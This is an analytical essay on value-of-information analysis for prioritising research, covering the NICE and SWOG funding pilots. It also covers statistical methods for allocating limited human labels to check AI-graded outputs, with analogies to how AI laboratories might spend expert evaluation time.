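Several of the problems arose before anyone had calculated the value of information. People had trouble stating the objective of the assessment, building the economic model and describing its uncertainty. The HTA pilot had encountered the same problem nearly 20 years earlier and concluded that everyone involved had to be clear from the start about which decision the research was meant to inform. Grimm and colleagues proposed organisational and cultural changes, training and better tools. They observed only one decision, so their list identifies possible barriers but not how often each occurs.

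In 2024, Grimm, Glynn and colleagues presented a broader comparison, *A Roadmap to the Use of Value of Information Analysis*, at an ISPOR conference in Barcelona. It covered Australia, Canada, England and Wales, the Netherlands and Norway. The researchers reviewed earlier research and completed questionnaires using public documents, their own experience and consultations with the agencies that decide whether to pay for new treatments. Only the Netherlands required VOI in the submissions used for these decisions, starting in October 2024.

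This requirement is narrower than the aim of the British pilots. Grimm and Glynn's group found three main uses for VOI: assessing the risk of a decision, identifying what drives that risk and evaluating research. An agency can treat a high EVPI as a warning that paying for a drug may be a costly mistake, and respond by negotiating a lower price without funding a study. The Dutch rule makes the calculation routine, but a research funder may still choose its trials by discussion.

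### How much of the delay was computation

Some VOI calculations used to be very slow. To estimate the EVPPI of one input, an analyst would fix that input at one value, run the model many times while varying the other inputs, and then repeat this for other values. Testing 1,000 values with 1,000 runs each takes a million runs. For a model that simulates individual patients and takes a minute per run, that would be almost two years on one computer.

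Regression methods, which Andronis lists among the main advances, avoid the repetition. The analyst runs the model perhaps 10,000 times with every input varying at once, which would take the same computer about a week. For each option *a*, a statistical program then fits a curve, ĝₐ(φ), that predicts net benefit from the input of interest, φ. The curve averages out the effects of everything else, so it can stand in for the inner average in the EVPPI formula:

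EVPPI ≈ average of [maxₐ ĝₐ(φ)] − maxₐ [average of ĝₐ(φ)]

Both averages are over the 10,000 draws. The same approach gives the EVSI if the analyst simulates a proposed study's result in each draw and fits the curve to those results instead.

These methods have removed most of the computing problem, but computing was never the main obstacle for simple models. In 2005 the NICE team already found EVPI and EVPPI fairly straightforward to calculate, while methods for EVSI were still under development. The team warned that patient-by-patient simulation could make the work very slow, but thought that for most other models the limit was the number of people who could do the analysis.

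### Time and skills

Building the model takes longer than calculating the value of information from it, as the times for different kinds of analysis show.

| Analysis | What the analyst starts with | Time |
|---|---|---|
| HTA pilot | A topic and published evidence | About 6 weeks' work over 10–12 weeks |
| NICE pilot | An existing model, in most cases with probabilities | About 5 weeks from approval to results |
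| Prospective payback | Possible trial results and forecasts of how practice would change | 1–4 weeks |
| Rapid VOI | Nine inputs, mostly from the application | Days |

Prospective payback is the main alternative to VOI. The analyst imagines possible results of a trial, predicts how doctors would respond to each and compares the outcome with what would happen without the trial. As Andronis notes, critics object that the method can favour research where practice has a lot of room to improve over research where nobody knows which treatment is best.

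Rapid VOI removes much of the time barrier for proposals with one main outcome, but faster computing does less to reduce the skills needed. In June 2026 the Society for Medical Decision Making offered a half-day VOI course with ready-made code for every example, and asked participants to already know something about economic evaluation and probabilistic analysis. Someone with that background can now learn the calculation in a morning, but an agency without such people still has to train or hire them.

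A funder must also decide who does the analysis. Applicants would bear the cost themselves but have an interest in the result, whereas the funder would have to pay independent analysts. Andronis sees advantages in independent analysis and suggests using it only for proposals that reach the final stages or exceed a certain cost. A single cost threshold would be awkward because some diseases need longer and larger trials than others.

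### Agencies without a single decision to improve

Faster methods do not remove the institutional barriers, which were severe at NICE. Its research committee promoted research questions to outside funders, such as the Medical Research Council and the Wellcome Trust, and did not fund studies itself. These funders were unfamiliar with VOI and saw their job as advancing knowledge more than supporting NICE's decisions. They also relied on conventional tests of statistical significance, which VOI's supporters consider irrelevant to choosing a treatment. A high EVPI estimate from NICE therefore gave them little reason to change their priorities.

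VOI also needs a single exchange rate between money and health, which NICE did not have. Its appraisal programme used different thresholds in different cases, and its other programmes had no explicit threshold. Suppose a treatment costs £2,500 more per patient and adds 0.1 QALYs on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. At £20,000 per QALY, the agency should reject the treatment, and the EVPI is £198 per patient. At £30,000, the agency should adopt it, and the EVPI is £381, nearly twice as high, although the evidence is the same. A committee comparing two estimates made at different thresholds could not tell whether they differed because of uncertainty or because of the value placed on a QALY.

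Claxton and colleagues replied in the NICE pilot that committees cannot avoid these judgements. Members who vote on proposals must already put some value on what each study would teach them, although they don't write it down. Voting also counts members for and against instead of averaging their estimates. Suppose a study costs £500,000, nine members think its information is worth £100,000 and the tenth thinks it is worth £10 million. A vote rejects the study nine to one, although the average estimate is £1.09 million. The average is a better guide only if the tenth member's opinion deserves as much weight as the others', but an explicit calculation at least makes the committee discuss why that member disagrees.

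Other objections concern what the calculation leaves out. Andronis notes that VOI favours common conditions, so research on rare diseases can look inefficient. VOI also does not count the benefits of reducing inequality or training new researchers. He recommends that panels treat the estimate as one input among several. This is sensible, but it makes the method's effect harder to measure, since a panel can overrule any estimate without saying how much weight it gave to other considerations.

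The Dutch case supports an institutional explanation for slow adoption. Analysts in all the jurisdictions compared in 2024 could use the same published methods and software, but only the Netherlands had made VOI compulsory. Differences in local expertise may also have contributed, and one country is weak evidence for a general rule.

An AI laboratory would avoid one of NICE's problems, because the same organisation pays for expert tests and decides whether to release the model. But it could easily reproduce the exchange-rate problem. If its biology team valued preventing a given amount of harm ten times as highly as its cyberattack team did, the biology tests would look more valuable even when the evidence and the stakes were the same.

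### Predicted and realised value

The strongest argument for VOI would be evidence that patients do better when funders use it, but neither British pilot tested this. The pilots examined whether analysts could produce the estimates on time, and did not compare the predicted value of research with what it later delivered. The Australian savings are also predictions. Andronis treats the validity of such estimates as unconfirmed and hard to check, because a trial's benefits take years to appear and researchers have to separate them from the effects of other changes in the meantime. Even a match between forecast and outcome could be luck, because several wrong assumptions may cancel out.

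The estimates are also hard to test because many good studies confirm the choice that the decision-maker would have made anyway. In the shoulder case, perfect information had a 78% chance of doing so, so a trial that changed no decision would not show that the estimate was wrong. Among 50 independent trials with the same odds, perfect information should overturn about 11 choices, but chance could easily produce anything from 5 to 17. Researchers would need a large set of past estimates to tell a good method from a mediocre one.

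IVTeam's *Tissue adhesive appears effective in reducing PIVC failure* reports a 2026 review by Chaerunnisa and colleagues, who found that tissue adhesive appears to reduce catheter failure in adults but remains unproven in children. This fits the Australian team's expectation that the adhesive was the better option. However, this single follow-up does not establish whether waiting for more trials was worthwhile, because that depends on how many patients went without the adhesive in the meantime and how likely the trials had been to change the choice.

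Standard estimates probably overstate the value research delivers in one respect and understate it in another. Heath, Brennan and Grimm point out in *Health Technology Decision-Making in an Imperfect World* that VOI analyses often assume everyone will get whichever treatment the research favours. If only 60% of shoulder patients received care in line with the findings and the rest were treated as they would have been anyway, the trial's best-case cost per QALY would rise from £4,500 to £7,500.

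The NICE pilot found a bias in the opposite direction. Analysts often have data on a proxy for what they want to know, such as how well a drug works under trial conditions, and treat it as the real quantity. Their models then understate the uncertainty, which usually makes research look less valuable than it is. But if the next study measures the same proxy, its results will be worth less than calculated. Similarly, spending more expert hours on one test of an AI model would give a more precise failure rate on that test without showing how well that rate predicts harm in real use.

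Andronis argues that agencies need not wait for validation, since they already rely on cost-effectiveness analyses that hardly anyone checks against outcomes. That is a fair reason to show a panel the estimates, but not a reason to expect the panel to choose better with them. Researchers can test part of this by showing a committee the estimates and seeing whether its choices change, as a group working with American cancer trials did. They can do this much sooner than they can measure patients' health.

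## An American cancer-trials committee that was shown the estimates

SWOG, formerly the Southwest Oncology Group, is a network of researchers who design and run publicly funded cancer trials in the United States. The National Cancer Institute (NCI), which funds SWOG, reports on a study of 182 trials that the group led or took part in between 1980 and 2017, with 148,028 patients. From February 2015 to December 2016, SWOG's executive committee scored nine proposed trials, looked at VOI estimates for each, then scored them again. Carlson, Kim and colleagues (2018) describe this pilot in *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review* and say they knew of no earlier attempt to build VOI into an established review process for American trials.

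A SWOG trial begins in a committee for one type of cancer. If that committee likes the idea, the proposal goes to the executive committee, whose members score it from 1 (best) to 5. They consider its scientific strength, whether it can recruit enough patients, whether it competes with SWOG trials already under way, and how it might affect care. Proposals that score well go on to the NCI, which makes the final funding decision.

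### An estimate in under a week

A full VOI analysis would have taken too long for the executive committee's timetable. With money from PCORI, an American institute that funds health research, the research team instead adapted a shortcut from *Minimal Modeling Approaches to Value of Information Analysis for Health Research* (Meltzer, Hoomans and colleagues, 2011). Minimal modelling skips the detailed course of a disease and works from the overall health outcomes of each treatment. *Systematizing the Use of Value of Information Analysis for Prioritizing Systematic Reviews* notes that this is possible when existing studies already report such outcomes.

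The team developed its method on nine past SWOG proposals, six of which measured something that happens before death, such as the time until a tumour grows. Bennette's doctoral dissertation, *Prioritizing research* (2015), describes the solution, a model with up to three states: alive and not yet at the trial's primary endpoint, alive and past it, or dead.

One of the nine proposals shows how the model works. It compared a new drug, trametinib, with standard chemotherapy in 92 patients with a form of advanced bowel cancer. Half the patients on chemotherapy would get worse within three months, and the investigators hoped trametinib would extend this median time to 4.8 months. If the risk is constant, the monthly rate of getting worse is ln 2 divided by the median time, which gives 0.231 for chemotherapy and 0.144 for trametinib if it worked as hoped.

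The model also needs a prior for trametinib's true rate. No proposal contained earlier evidence in a usable form, so Bennette used the record of similar publicly funded cancer trials. About 60% of these had favoured the new treatment, and about 25% had found a statistically significant benefit. She therefore gave trametinib a 60% chance of beating its comparator (a rate below 0.231) and a 25% chance of working as well as its investigators hoped (a rate below 0.144). She used the same two probabilities for every other drug.

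A computer then simulated possible results of the trial, updated the prior for each one and worked out which treatment doctors would use. In the model, doctors switched to the new drug once it had at least an 80% chance of being better, whatever it cost. On average, the trial's evidence would add 0.094 QALYs per patient, worth $9,400 at $100,000 per QALY, but also about $15,800 in treatment costs. The trial's estimated value was therefore −$6,400 per patient. With 16,400 patients a year facing the choice and the evidence staying relevant for ten years, the total loss was about $720 million.

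An ordinary EVSI cannot be negative, but SWOG's estimates could be, because the simulated doctors ignored costs that the analysts counted. A negative estimate meant that the trial was likely to lead doctors to prescribe a drug that was poor value for money. The evidence could still help someone choosing a treatment on health grounds alone.

Bennette, Veenstra and colleagues reported in *Development and Evaluation of an Approach to Using Value of Information Analyses* (2016) that the model suited eight of the nine proposals. The ninth had survival as its primary endpoint, but the bone drugs it compared for early breast cancer were likely to differ in side effects and quality of life. For the other eight, one researcher needed four to five hours per proposal, mostly to find suitable inputs and check them with clinicians, and the whole process took less than a week.

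### Objections to costs and patient numbers

The team trained about 200 SWOG members through meetings, conference calls and online material, and asked for their criticisms before settling the method. Members disagreed about costs. A slight majority thought SWOG should pursue the greatest improvement in health regardless of cost. One told the team, "You can't say an improvement in survival is a negative because of costs." Others argued that SWOG did not control drug prices and often could not know them in advance. A slightly smaller group said that ignoring costs would be "naïve and shortsighted".

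The team responded by reporting two versions of each estimate, a clinical one that counted only health and a comprehensive one that also subtracted treatment costs. All eight past proposals had positive clinical estimates, but five turned negative once costs were included. Members who studied rare cancers objected that population totals favour common diseases, so the team added estimates per patient.

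These changes made the method easier to accept, but each member saw several figures for each proposal and could rely on whichever suited their view of SWOG's purpose. In the pilot, every clinical estimate was positive, from $0.13 billion to $16.53 billion, while the comprehensive estimates ranged from −$2.1 billion to $16.46 billion. A member who cared only about health could reasonably ignore a negative comprehensive figure.

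For the pilot, the team also planned to replace the historical odds with the disease committees' estimates of each trial's chances. The clinicians found these estimates hard to give, so the team designed a survey that included the historical rates as a guide, and kept the historical method as an alternative. The team surveyed whole disease committees because the people proposing a trial were likely to be optimistic about it.

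### Nine proposals scored twice

The table shows the comprehensive estimates, which value a QALY at $150,000, and the committee's average scores. A higher score is worse.

| Proposed trial | Planned patients | Estimate per patient | Estimate for all patients | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stomach, phase II | 219 | −$70,840 | −$1.1 billion | 2.50 | 3.40 |
| Breast, phase II | 276 | $157,673 | $2.4 billion | 2.75 | 2.88 |
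| Pancreas, phase II | 132 | $13,033 | $0.73 billion | 2.50 | 2.83 |
| Breast, phase II | 60 | −$6,502 | −$0.033 billion | 2.88 | 3.38 |
| Breast, phase III | 1,000 | −$28,497 | −$0.067 billion | 2.50 | 2.56 |
| Bladder, phase III | 616 | $28,422 | $2.4 billion | 2.75 | 2.50 |
| Bowel, phase II | 86 | −$66,106 | −$1.1 billion | 2.22 | 2.50 |
| Bowel, phase II | 102 | −$14,654 | −$2.1 billion | 3.00 | 4.00 |
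| Cancer of unknown origin, phase III | 600 | $292,360 | $16.46 billion | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Seven of the nine scores got worse, and one, for the bladder trial, improved. The trial in cancer of unknown origin had by far the highest estimate, but its score was the worst at the start and did not change. No change was large enough to turn an approval into a rejection or the reverse.

Carlson and colleagues report that the rankings before and after differed significantly (P = 0.03). However, the project's final report, *Can value-of-Information estimates help funding organizations prioritize which cancer studies to fund?* (Ramsey, 2018), describes the test as a comparison of scores, and the published scores do give a P value of about 0.03. The test therefore shows that scores tended to move in one direction. If every score had worsened by half a point, the result would have been even more significant,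 but the order would have stayed the same. The order did change, mainly because the stomach trial fell from joint second to seventh and the bladder trial rose from joint fifth to joint first.

Six scores moved in the direction the comprehensive estimate suggested, two moved the other way and one did not change. Carlson and colleagues found no association between the estimates and the score changes (all P > 0.1), but this result is doubtful because they again name the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which cannot measure whether two different quantities rise and fall together. A rank correlation can measure this, and in the nine rows above it is −0.76 (P about 0.02) between the estimate for all patients and the change in score, meaning that scores worsened less where estimates were higher. With the per-patient estimates it is −0.57 (P about 0.1). Nine proposals are too few to establish a relationship,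 especially with a test chosen after the results were known, but they don't support the claim that the scores moved independently of the estimates. The study's data became public in October 2025 as Ramsey's *Structured Approach to Prioritizing Cancer Research Using Stakeholders and Value of Information*.

Twelve of the committee's 15 members completed the closing survey. Five favoured adding VOI to the review process, five were neutral and two were against. Six said the estimates had helped them, and one said the material had hindered the review. None had known much about VOI beforehand, but by the end nine felt confident interpreting it.

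Nine members also answered a survey at the start. Their average rating of the importance of economic value rose from 3.78 to 4.78 out of 7, while their rating of current uncertainty fell from 4.89 to 4.56. The fall may be due to chance, but a course in VOI should raise that rating. A few members took no part in the training or evaluation, so the survey may overstate how favourable the committee was.

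### What moved the scores

PCORI's summary states that the VOI data caused the committee to change its scores. The pilot cannot show this, because no comparison group scored the proposals twice without seeing the estimates. Members may have changed their scores because they had more time to think.

The same people may not have voted both times. SWOG's votes are anonymous, and the researchers had only averages. The first bowel trial averaged 2.22 in one vote and 2.50 in the other. If members gave whole-number scores, an average of 2.22 on a committee of this size requires nine voters, while 2.50 requires an even number, so at least one person would have joined or left between the two votes.

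Evidence from another experiment suggests that a second vote changes little by itself. Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from 'peers'* reports on an experiment involving Misha Teplitskiy of Harvard, in which 47.1% of reviewers changed their rating after seeing other people's scores. Nobody changed their rating in a control group that could revise but saw no other scores. But SWOG's members scored during committee meetings and could have influenced one another in ways that isolated reviewers could not.

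SWOG's scores are also evidence against a general drift toward harsher scoring, which should have affected both groups of proposals. Scores worsened by an average of 0.55 points for the five proposals with negative estimates, but by only 0.05 for the four with positive estimates. However, members may have noticed the high drug prices themselves and would have marked those trials down even without the estimates.

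The committee probably did respond to the estimates, and more strongly to negative ones than to positive ones. Every negative estimate was followed by a worse score, but only one of the four positive estimates was followed by a better one. Other research on reviewers has found the same imbalance. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports experiments in which 369 evaluators at seven universities were more likely to lower their scores after seeing critical ones than to raise them after seeing favourable ones. *Peer review* reports an experiment in which a proposal's risks affected reviewers' scores more than its strengths did. If a funder approves everything above a fixed score, showing reviewers VOI estimates might therefore lead it to approve fewer trials without choosing better ones.

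The committee had good reasons to give the estimates limited weight. The model assumed that each proposal was scientifically sound and that the trial would finish. But Bennette found that 145 of 787 trials (18%) in the NCI's network had recruited fewer than half the patients they planned for. SWOG also sees rare cancers as part of its mission because drug companies are less likely to study them.

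Recruitment problems alone cannot easily explain the score of the trial in cancer of unknown origin. Even with a 90% chance of failure, its estimate would be about $1.6 billion, the third highest of the nine. Members must have doubted the estimate or objected to something it left out. They may have been right, but nobody recorded their reasons, so readers cannot tell from the pilot whether members used good judgement or refused to use the evidence.

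### Scores that changed no decision

The committee would have approved and rejected the same proposals without the estimates, so by VOI's standard they had no value for the nine decisions. Carlson and colleagues note a similar outcome in Britain, where committees found VOI results interesting but made the same decisions. Nine decisions are too few to show that estimates never change a decision. If estimates changed one decision in ten, there would still be a 39% chance of seeing no changes in nine. At the usual 95% level, the pilot rules out only rates above about 28%.

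SWOG's decision process also gave the estimates little chance to affect its decisions. The committee scored proposals as they arrived, so a proposal could move up or down the ranking without displacing another. If SWOG had been choosing only four of the nine, the bladder trial would have replaced the stomach trial under the new scores. By the model's figures, that swap would have been worth $3.5 billion.

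Bennette tried this kind of comparison on the nine past proposals, of which SWOG had approved five. She multiplied each trial's clinical value by its chance of recruiting enough patients, after subtracting the cost of running it, to get an expected return *r*. With *v* as the number of patients a trial needs, the task was to choose the set that would

maximise Σ xᵢrᵢ, subject to Σ xᵢvᵢ ≤ 5,851

where *x* is 1 for a chosen trial and 0 for the rest, and 5,851 is the number of patients in the five approved trials. SWOG's choices had an expected return of $11.3 billion. The best set contained six trials and returned $26.3 billion with about 200 fewer patients. It included two breast cancer trials that SWOG had rejected, although they had the highest clinical returns of all.

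The $15 billion gap measures how far the committee's decisions differed from the model's estimates, and it is evidence of bad choices only if the model was right. It may not have been, because it used the same odds of success for every new treatment and so left out whatever members knew about a particular drug. Bennette herself calls such gains an upper limit, since the committee had other aims and could not have known which proposals would arrive later.

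A funder can give estimates more influence by deciding in advance how to use them. The *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2* does this for research on recruiting people to trials. It encourages further study of a recruitment method only if the research could bring in at least 4.71 more participants per 1,000. This makes the role of VOI clear, but the threshold is the median of all the methods, so about half will pass regardless of how much the research is worth.

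### A trial of the estimates themselves

A better test would randomly give half the committee the value-of-information estimate for each proposal and the other half a neutral summary of the same length. All members would score the proposal, read their material and score it again before discussing it. Both halves would judge the same trial, so differences between trials could not distort the comparison. Coded ballots would let researchers track individual members anonymously. Members would also rank the proposals within a fixed budget and give a reason whenever they went against an estimate. They should see one main figure, agreed beforehand.

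Researchers could instead randomise whole proposals, which would let the committee deliberate normally but would take far longer. The changes in SWOG's nine scores had a standard deviation of 0.41 points. With that much variation, researchers would need about 25 proposals with estimates and 25 without to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an average effect of a third of a point. At the pilot's pace, SWOG would need more than ten years to reach that number.

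Effects on decisions are even harder to detect. If estimates changed 10% of approvals and a second vote alone changed 2%, researchers would need about 135 proposals in each group. Few research funders could reach that number alone. An AI laboratory that made five decisions a week about where to send its experts would make the required 270 in about a year.

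## Dividing human labels among 68 tasks

AI systems can cheaply answer or grade thousands of items, but their reliability varies from task to task. To measure it, an organisation usually needs people to label some of the same items. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, ask how to divide one budget for human labels among many such tasks.

The goal here is an accurate average for every task, such as the share of contract summaries that contain a serious error, whereas SWOG's committee had to choose between trials. Ye and colleagues tested their method on a survey, treating each of its 68 questions as a task. A laboratory could use medical answers, contracts and code as its tasks instead.

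### Correcting many AI answers with a few human labels

Suppose an AI grader has marked 12% of a model's 100,000 answers as wrong, and experts then check a random sample of 200 from all 100,000. In this sample, the grader marked 11% as wrong and the experts marked 14%. The grader undercounted errors by three percentage points, so the best guess for the full set is 12 + 3 = 15%.

This is prediction-powered inference, which uses a few human labels to correct many AI predictions. Anastasios Angelopoulos and four co-authors introduced it under this name in 2023, although survey statisticians had long used an equivalent formula, as Mani, Xu and colleagues note in *No Free Lunch* (2025). If the experts' sample is random, the corrected estimate is right on average however bad the AI's predictions are, though worse predictions make it less precise.

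A later version, PPI++, also adjusts how much weight the AI gets:

estimate = Ȳ + λ(F̄ₐₗₗ − F̄ₛₐₘₚₗₑ)

Here Ȳ is the average human label, the two F̄ terms are the AI's average over all items and over the experts' sample, and λ is a number from 0 (ignore the AI) to 1 (apply the full correction). The best λ leaves the least unexplained variation between items:

A = minimum over λ of Var(Y − λF)

With n human labels and a very large pool of AI answers, the variance of the estimate is A/n. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, call A the rectification difficulty. A is low when people's answers hardly vary or when the AI's answers rise and fall with them.

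If r is the correlation between human and AI answers and the best λ lies between 0 and 1, then A = Var(Y) × (1 − r²). A correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance, but a correlation of 0.3 removes only 9%. AI answers therefore save many human labels only when they correlate strongly with human answers.

### The Neyman rule

Give each task an importance w, a difficulty A and a cost per label c. The aim is to choose the number of labels n for each task so as to

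minimise Σ wA/n, subject to Σ cn ≤ B

where B is the budget. One more label lowers a task's weighted error by about wA/n², so a unit of money spent on that task lowers it by wA/(cn²). If this figure is higher for one task than for another, moving money towards the first reduces the total error. At the best split, the figure must be the same for every task, which means that

n ∝ √(wA/c)

The statistician Jerzy Neyman published the original form of this rule for surveys in 1934. A task should get twice as many labels if it is four times as important, is four times as difficult, or costs a quarter as much per label.

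In the survey, difficulty ranged from 0.024 to 0.239. If the two questions at these extremes have equal importance and cost, the Neyman rule divides labels between them in proportion to the square roots of their difficulties, 0.155 and 0.489. Out of 100 labels, the easy question gets 24 and the hard one 76. The summed variance is 0.024/24 + 0.239/76 = 0.00414, about 21% less than the 0.00526 from an equal split. Relative to that split, the hard question's variance falls by a third and the easy one's doubles.

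The allocation has to use the square root of difficulty. Dividing the labels in proportion to difficulty itself would give the easy question 9 labels and the hard one 91, and the total error would be no lower than under an equal split.

### Learning the difficulties while spending the budget

Nobody knows the difficulties before people have labelled anything. Ye and colleagues estimate them from the same labels that they buy for the averages, using an upper-confidence-bound policy. The policy treats each task as somewhat harder than it looks so far, especially when the task has few labels. It works as follows:

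1. Buy three human labels for every task and get the AI's answers to the same items.
2. For each task, find the λ that fits best so far and calculate the variance left over, Â, as an estimate of A.
3. Add a bonus to Â that shrinks as the task collects labels.
4. Calculate w(Â + bonus)/(cn²) for every task, and buy the next label for the task with the highest result.
5. Update that task's λ and Â, and return to step 3 until the money runs out.

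Without the bonus, a task can stop getting labels by chance. If an AI system fails on 10% of items, the first three labels have a 73% chance of all agreeing. If they do, the estimated difficulty is zero and the task gets no more labels. When Ye and colleagues removed the bonus in the survey, the error at 2,000 labels was about 4.7 times that of an equal split.

They also prove that the policy's expected shortfall against the ideal split shrinks at least as fast as ln B/B², while the error itself shrinks in proportion to 1/B. With a large enough budget, the extra error from learning is therefore negligible relative to the total. The proof covers a version of the policy with a more cautious bonus than the one used in their experiments.

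An organisation can update the calculation after each batch of labels, so experts do not have to wait for a new assignment after every item. It could also run a pilot and then set the split once. Ye and colleagues tried a pilot that used half the money remaining after the first three labels per question, and at 2,000 labels the result was no more accurate than an equal split. Ye and Yoganarasimhan instead predict the difficulties from past surveys before collecting any new data. A laboratory that has tested several earlier models might have suitable records, but a new model may fail on different tasks.

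### A large gain in simulation and a small one in the survey

The simulation had 100 tasks whose difficulties varied widely. The survey data came from Twin-2K-500, in which over 2,000 people answered questions about topics such as framing effects and attitudes to risk. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, had predicted each person's answers from a profile. Ye and colleagues drew labels from people's existing answers 500 times, rather than collecting new ones, and compared each policy's estimates with the averages for the full data.

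| | Simulation | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Expected error above the ideal at 2,000 labels, learned split | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Expected error above the ideal at 2,000 labels, equal split | 36.4% | 10.3% |
| Actual error of the learned split at 2,000 labels, against an equal split | 24.3% lower | 2.7% lower |
| Most labels saved by the learned split for the same accuracy | 22.7% | 4.5% |
| Most labels saved by the ideal split | 25.7% | 9.3% |

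Both splits in the table use the same AI correction, so the differences come from the allocation alone. The 4.5% saving in the survey amounts to 180 of the 4,000 labels an equal split would need. With fewer than about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question, the equal split was slightly more accurate.

These comparisons treat all questions as equally important and equally expensive. Ye and colleagues also gave the survey questions invented weights and costs, each ranging from 0.25 to 1.75, and linked them to difficulty in different ways. The table shows the results for a budget of 2,000.

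| Harder questions are | Error of the learned split, against an equal split |
|---|---|
| More important and cheaper to label | 39.8% lower |
| More important and more expensive | 1.1% higher (may be chance) |
| Less important and cheaper | 3.5% lower |
| Less important and more expensive | 4.5% higher |
| Unrelated to importance and cost | 14.8% lower |

The 40% improvement requires the most important tasks to also be the hardest and the cheapest to label. An AI laboratory's situation is more likely to resemble the second row, because its hardest tasks may be dangerous ones that only expensive specialists can judge. Importance and cost then cancel out in the Neyman rule, so only differences in difficulty affect how the labels are divided.

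### Why the survey left so little to gain

Even knowing every difficulty in advance could have saved only 7.7% to 9.3% of the labels. The difficulties varied tenfold, but the best number of labels for a question grows with the square root of its difficulty, so it varied only about threefold, and most questions were far from the extremes. When Ye and colleagues made all the difficulties equal, an equal split was the best policy, and trying to learn the difficulties only wasted labels.

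The AI's answers were also poor. GPT-4.1-mini predicted the same answer for every respondent on 21 of the 68 questions, which made its predictions useless there. Its highest correlation with human answers on any question was 0.58. Compared with plain human averages, the AI correction cut the error by 36.5% in the simulation but by only 2.5% in the survey at 2,000 labels.

Using a weak AI can even make an estimate worse, because the analyst has to estimate λ from the same few labels. Mani and colleagues show that for normally distributed data, PPI++ beats using human labels alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2). At 15 labels per question, this threshold is 0.28, and the correlation exceeds it for only 10 of the 68 questions. Survey answers are not normally distributed, so the threshold is a rough guide.

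A stronger model would help, up to a point. In one test, Ye and colleagues replaced the AI's answers with artificial ones that had a correlation of 0.65 with human answers on half the questions and 0.95 on the other half. The learned split then had about 10% less error than the equal split. But no predictor can remove the difficulty that comes from people changing their answers. Respondents who had answered the same questions earlier scored 0.817 for agreement between their earlier and later answers, where 1 means identical, while the AI scored 0.757 against the later answers.

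The policy also lost some of the available gain because it used the same labels to estimate each average and to decide which question to label next. On a yes-or-no question, a run of identical answers pushes the average towards 0 or 1 and makes the question look easy. The policy then switches to other questions while the average is still wrong. This mostly affected the survey's 25 yes-or-no questions. When Ye and colleagues kept the same number of labels per question but drew fresh ones, the learned split's advantage at 2,000 labels rose from 2.7% to 7.2%.

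A larger bonus recovers some of this loss. With a bonus four times as large, the learned split had 4.5% less error than the equal split at 2,000 labels and also had less error at 500. But this result comes from the same survey, so a laboratory could not assume that the same bonus size would suit its own tasks.

### Choosing between a cheap and an expensive rater

Ye and colleagues treat AI answers as free and divide human labels among tasks. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, consider one task and divide the money between a cheap rater and an expensive one. The cheap rater scores every item that the budget covers, and the expensive rater also scores a random fraction p. If the raters cost c₁ and c₂ per item, the best fraction is

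p = √[(c₁/c₂) × E/(V − E)]

where V is the variance of the expensive ratings and E is the cheap rater's average squared error against them. If E is nearly as large as V, the formula no longer applies and all the money should go to the expensive rater.

Suppose experts would judge half of a model's answers acceptable, so V is 0.25, and an AI grader costs a hundredth as much as an expert. If the grader is wrong on 5% of answers, experts should check 5% of the answers, and the variance of the estimate is 71% lower than if the laboratory spent the whole budget on experts. If the grader is wrong on 20%, experts should check 20%, and the variance is only 12% lower.

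The expensive rater can also check some items more often than others. The best probability of checking an item is again a square root, this time of the cheap rater's expected squared error on that item, capped at 1. This makes the calculation similar to choosing single outputs for review.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their rules by estimating how often people would prefer GPT-4's answers to Claude 2.1's, with another AI model standing in for the expensive rater. The item-by-item rule cost about 40% as much as using the expensive rater alone to reach the same accuracy, but its settings came from earlier comparisons of other models. The gains were smaller when they had to estimate the settings from the first 200 labels. On a question-answering test with real human labels, varying the probability of requesting a label by item was little better than using a well-chosen fixed fraction.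 A fixed fraction is therefore a sensible start for a laboratory that does not yet know which items its AI grader gets wrong.

*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several AI predictors with different prices. The method chooses which predictors to use on each item, and the same budget pays for both the predictors and the human labels.

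### When accurate estimates are a fair substitute for better decisions

All these methods aim for accuracy. Ye and colleagues justify this by considering decisions that can be adjusted gradually. Suppose a company sets the number of support staff according to its estimate of how often an AI assistant fails. A slightly wrong estimate leads to slightly too many or too few staff. Near the best number, the cost of a mistake grows roughly with the square of the error:

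loss ≈ ½k × (estimate − truth)²

The constant k measures how quickly the loss grows as errors get larger. If the importance weights are proportional to k, minimising the weighted squared error also minimises the expected loss, at least when errors are small.

This link does not hold when a decision depends on a yes-or-no threshold. Suppose a laboratory lets its model handle a task without supervision if the failure rate is at most 5%. After labeling 100 outputs on each of two tasks, experts have found 30 failures on the first and 4 on the second. The laboratory can collect another 100 labels. With equal weights and costs, the Neyman rule would assign about 210 of the 300 total labels to the first task and 90 to the second, because a 30% failure rate has a much higher variance than a 4% rate. The second task already has 100 labels, so all the new ones would go to the first.

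Another 100 labels on the first task would be wasted, because even if experts found no failures, its estimated failure rate would be 15%, three times the 5% limit. On the second task, seven more failures would raise the estimate to 5.5% and reverse the decision. All the new labels should therefore go to the second task, although they would reduce the total estimation error less than labels on the first task would. A calculation of the expected value of sample information (EVSI) for a threshold decision reflects this difference because it counts only results that could change the decision.

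Accuracy is a better target when many people will use the same estimate with different limits. One customer may accept a 5% failure rate and another only 1%, and the laboratory may not know who will use the estimate. If the limits are spread evenly over the likely range, and the loss from a wrong choice is proportional to the distance between the true rate and the limit, the average loss is again proportional to the squared error. The Neyman rule is therefore better suited to a published table of failure rates than to a decision about whether to release a particular model.

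### Rare failures

A failure that occurs once in 1,000 answers has a variance of 0.001, a twenty-fourth of the lowest difficulty in the survey. With equal weights, the Neyman rule would give this task one label for every 16 it gave a task with a 50% failure rate. To get the same number of labels, the rare-failure task would need a weight 250 times as high. A laboratory that cares about rare disasters has to include their severity in the weights, because the variance does not reflect it.

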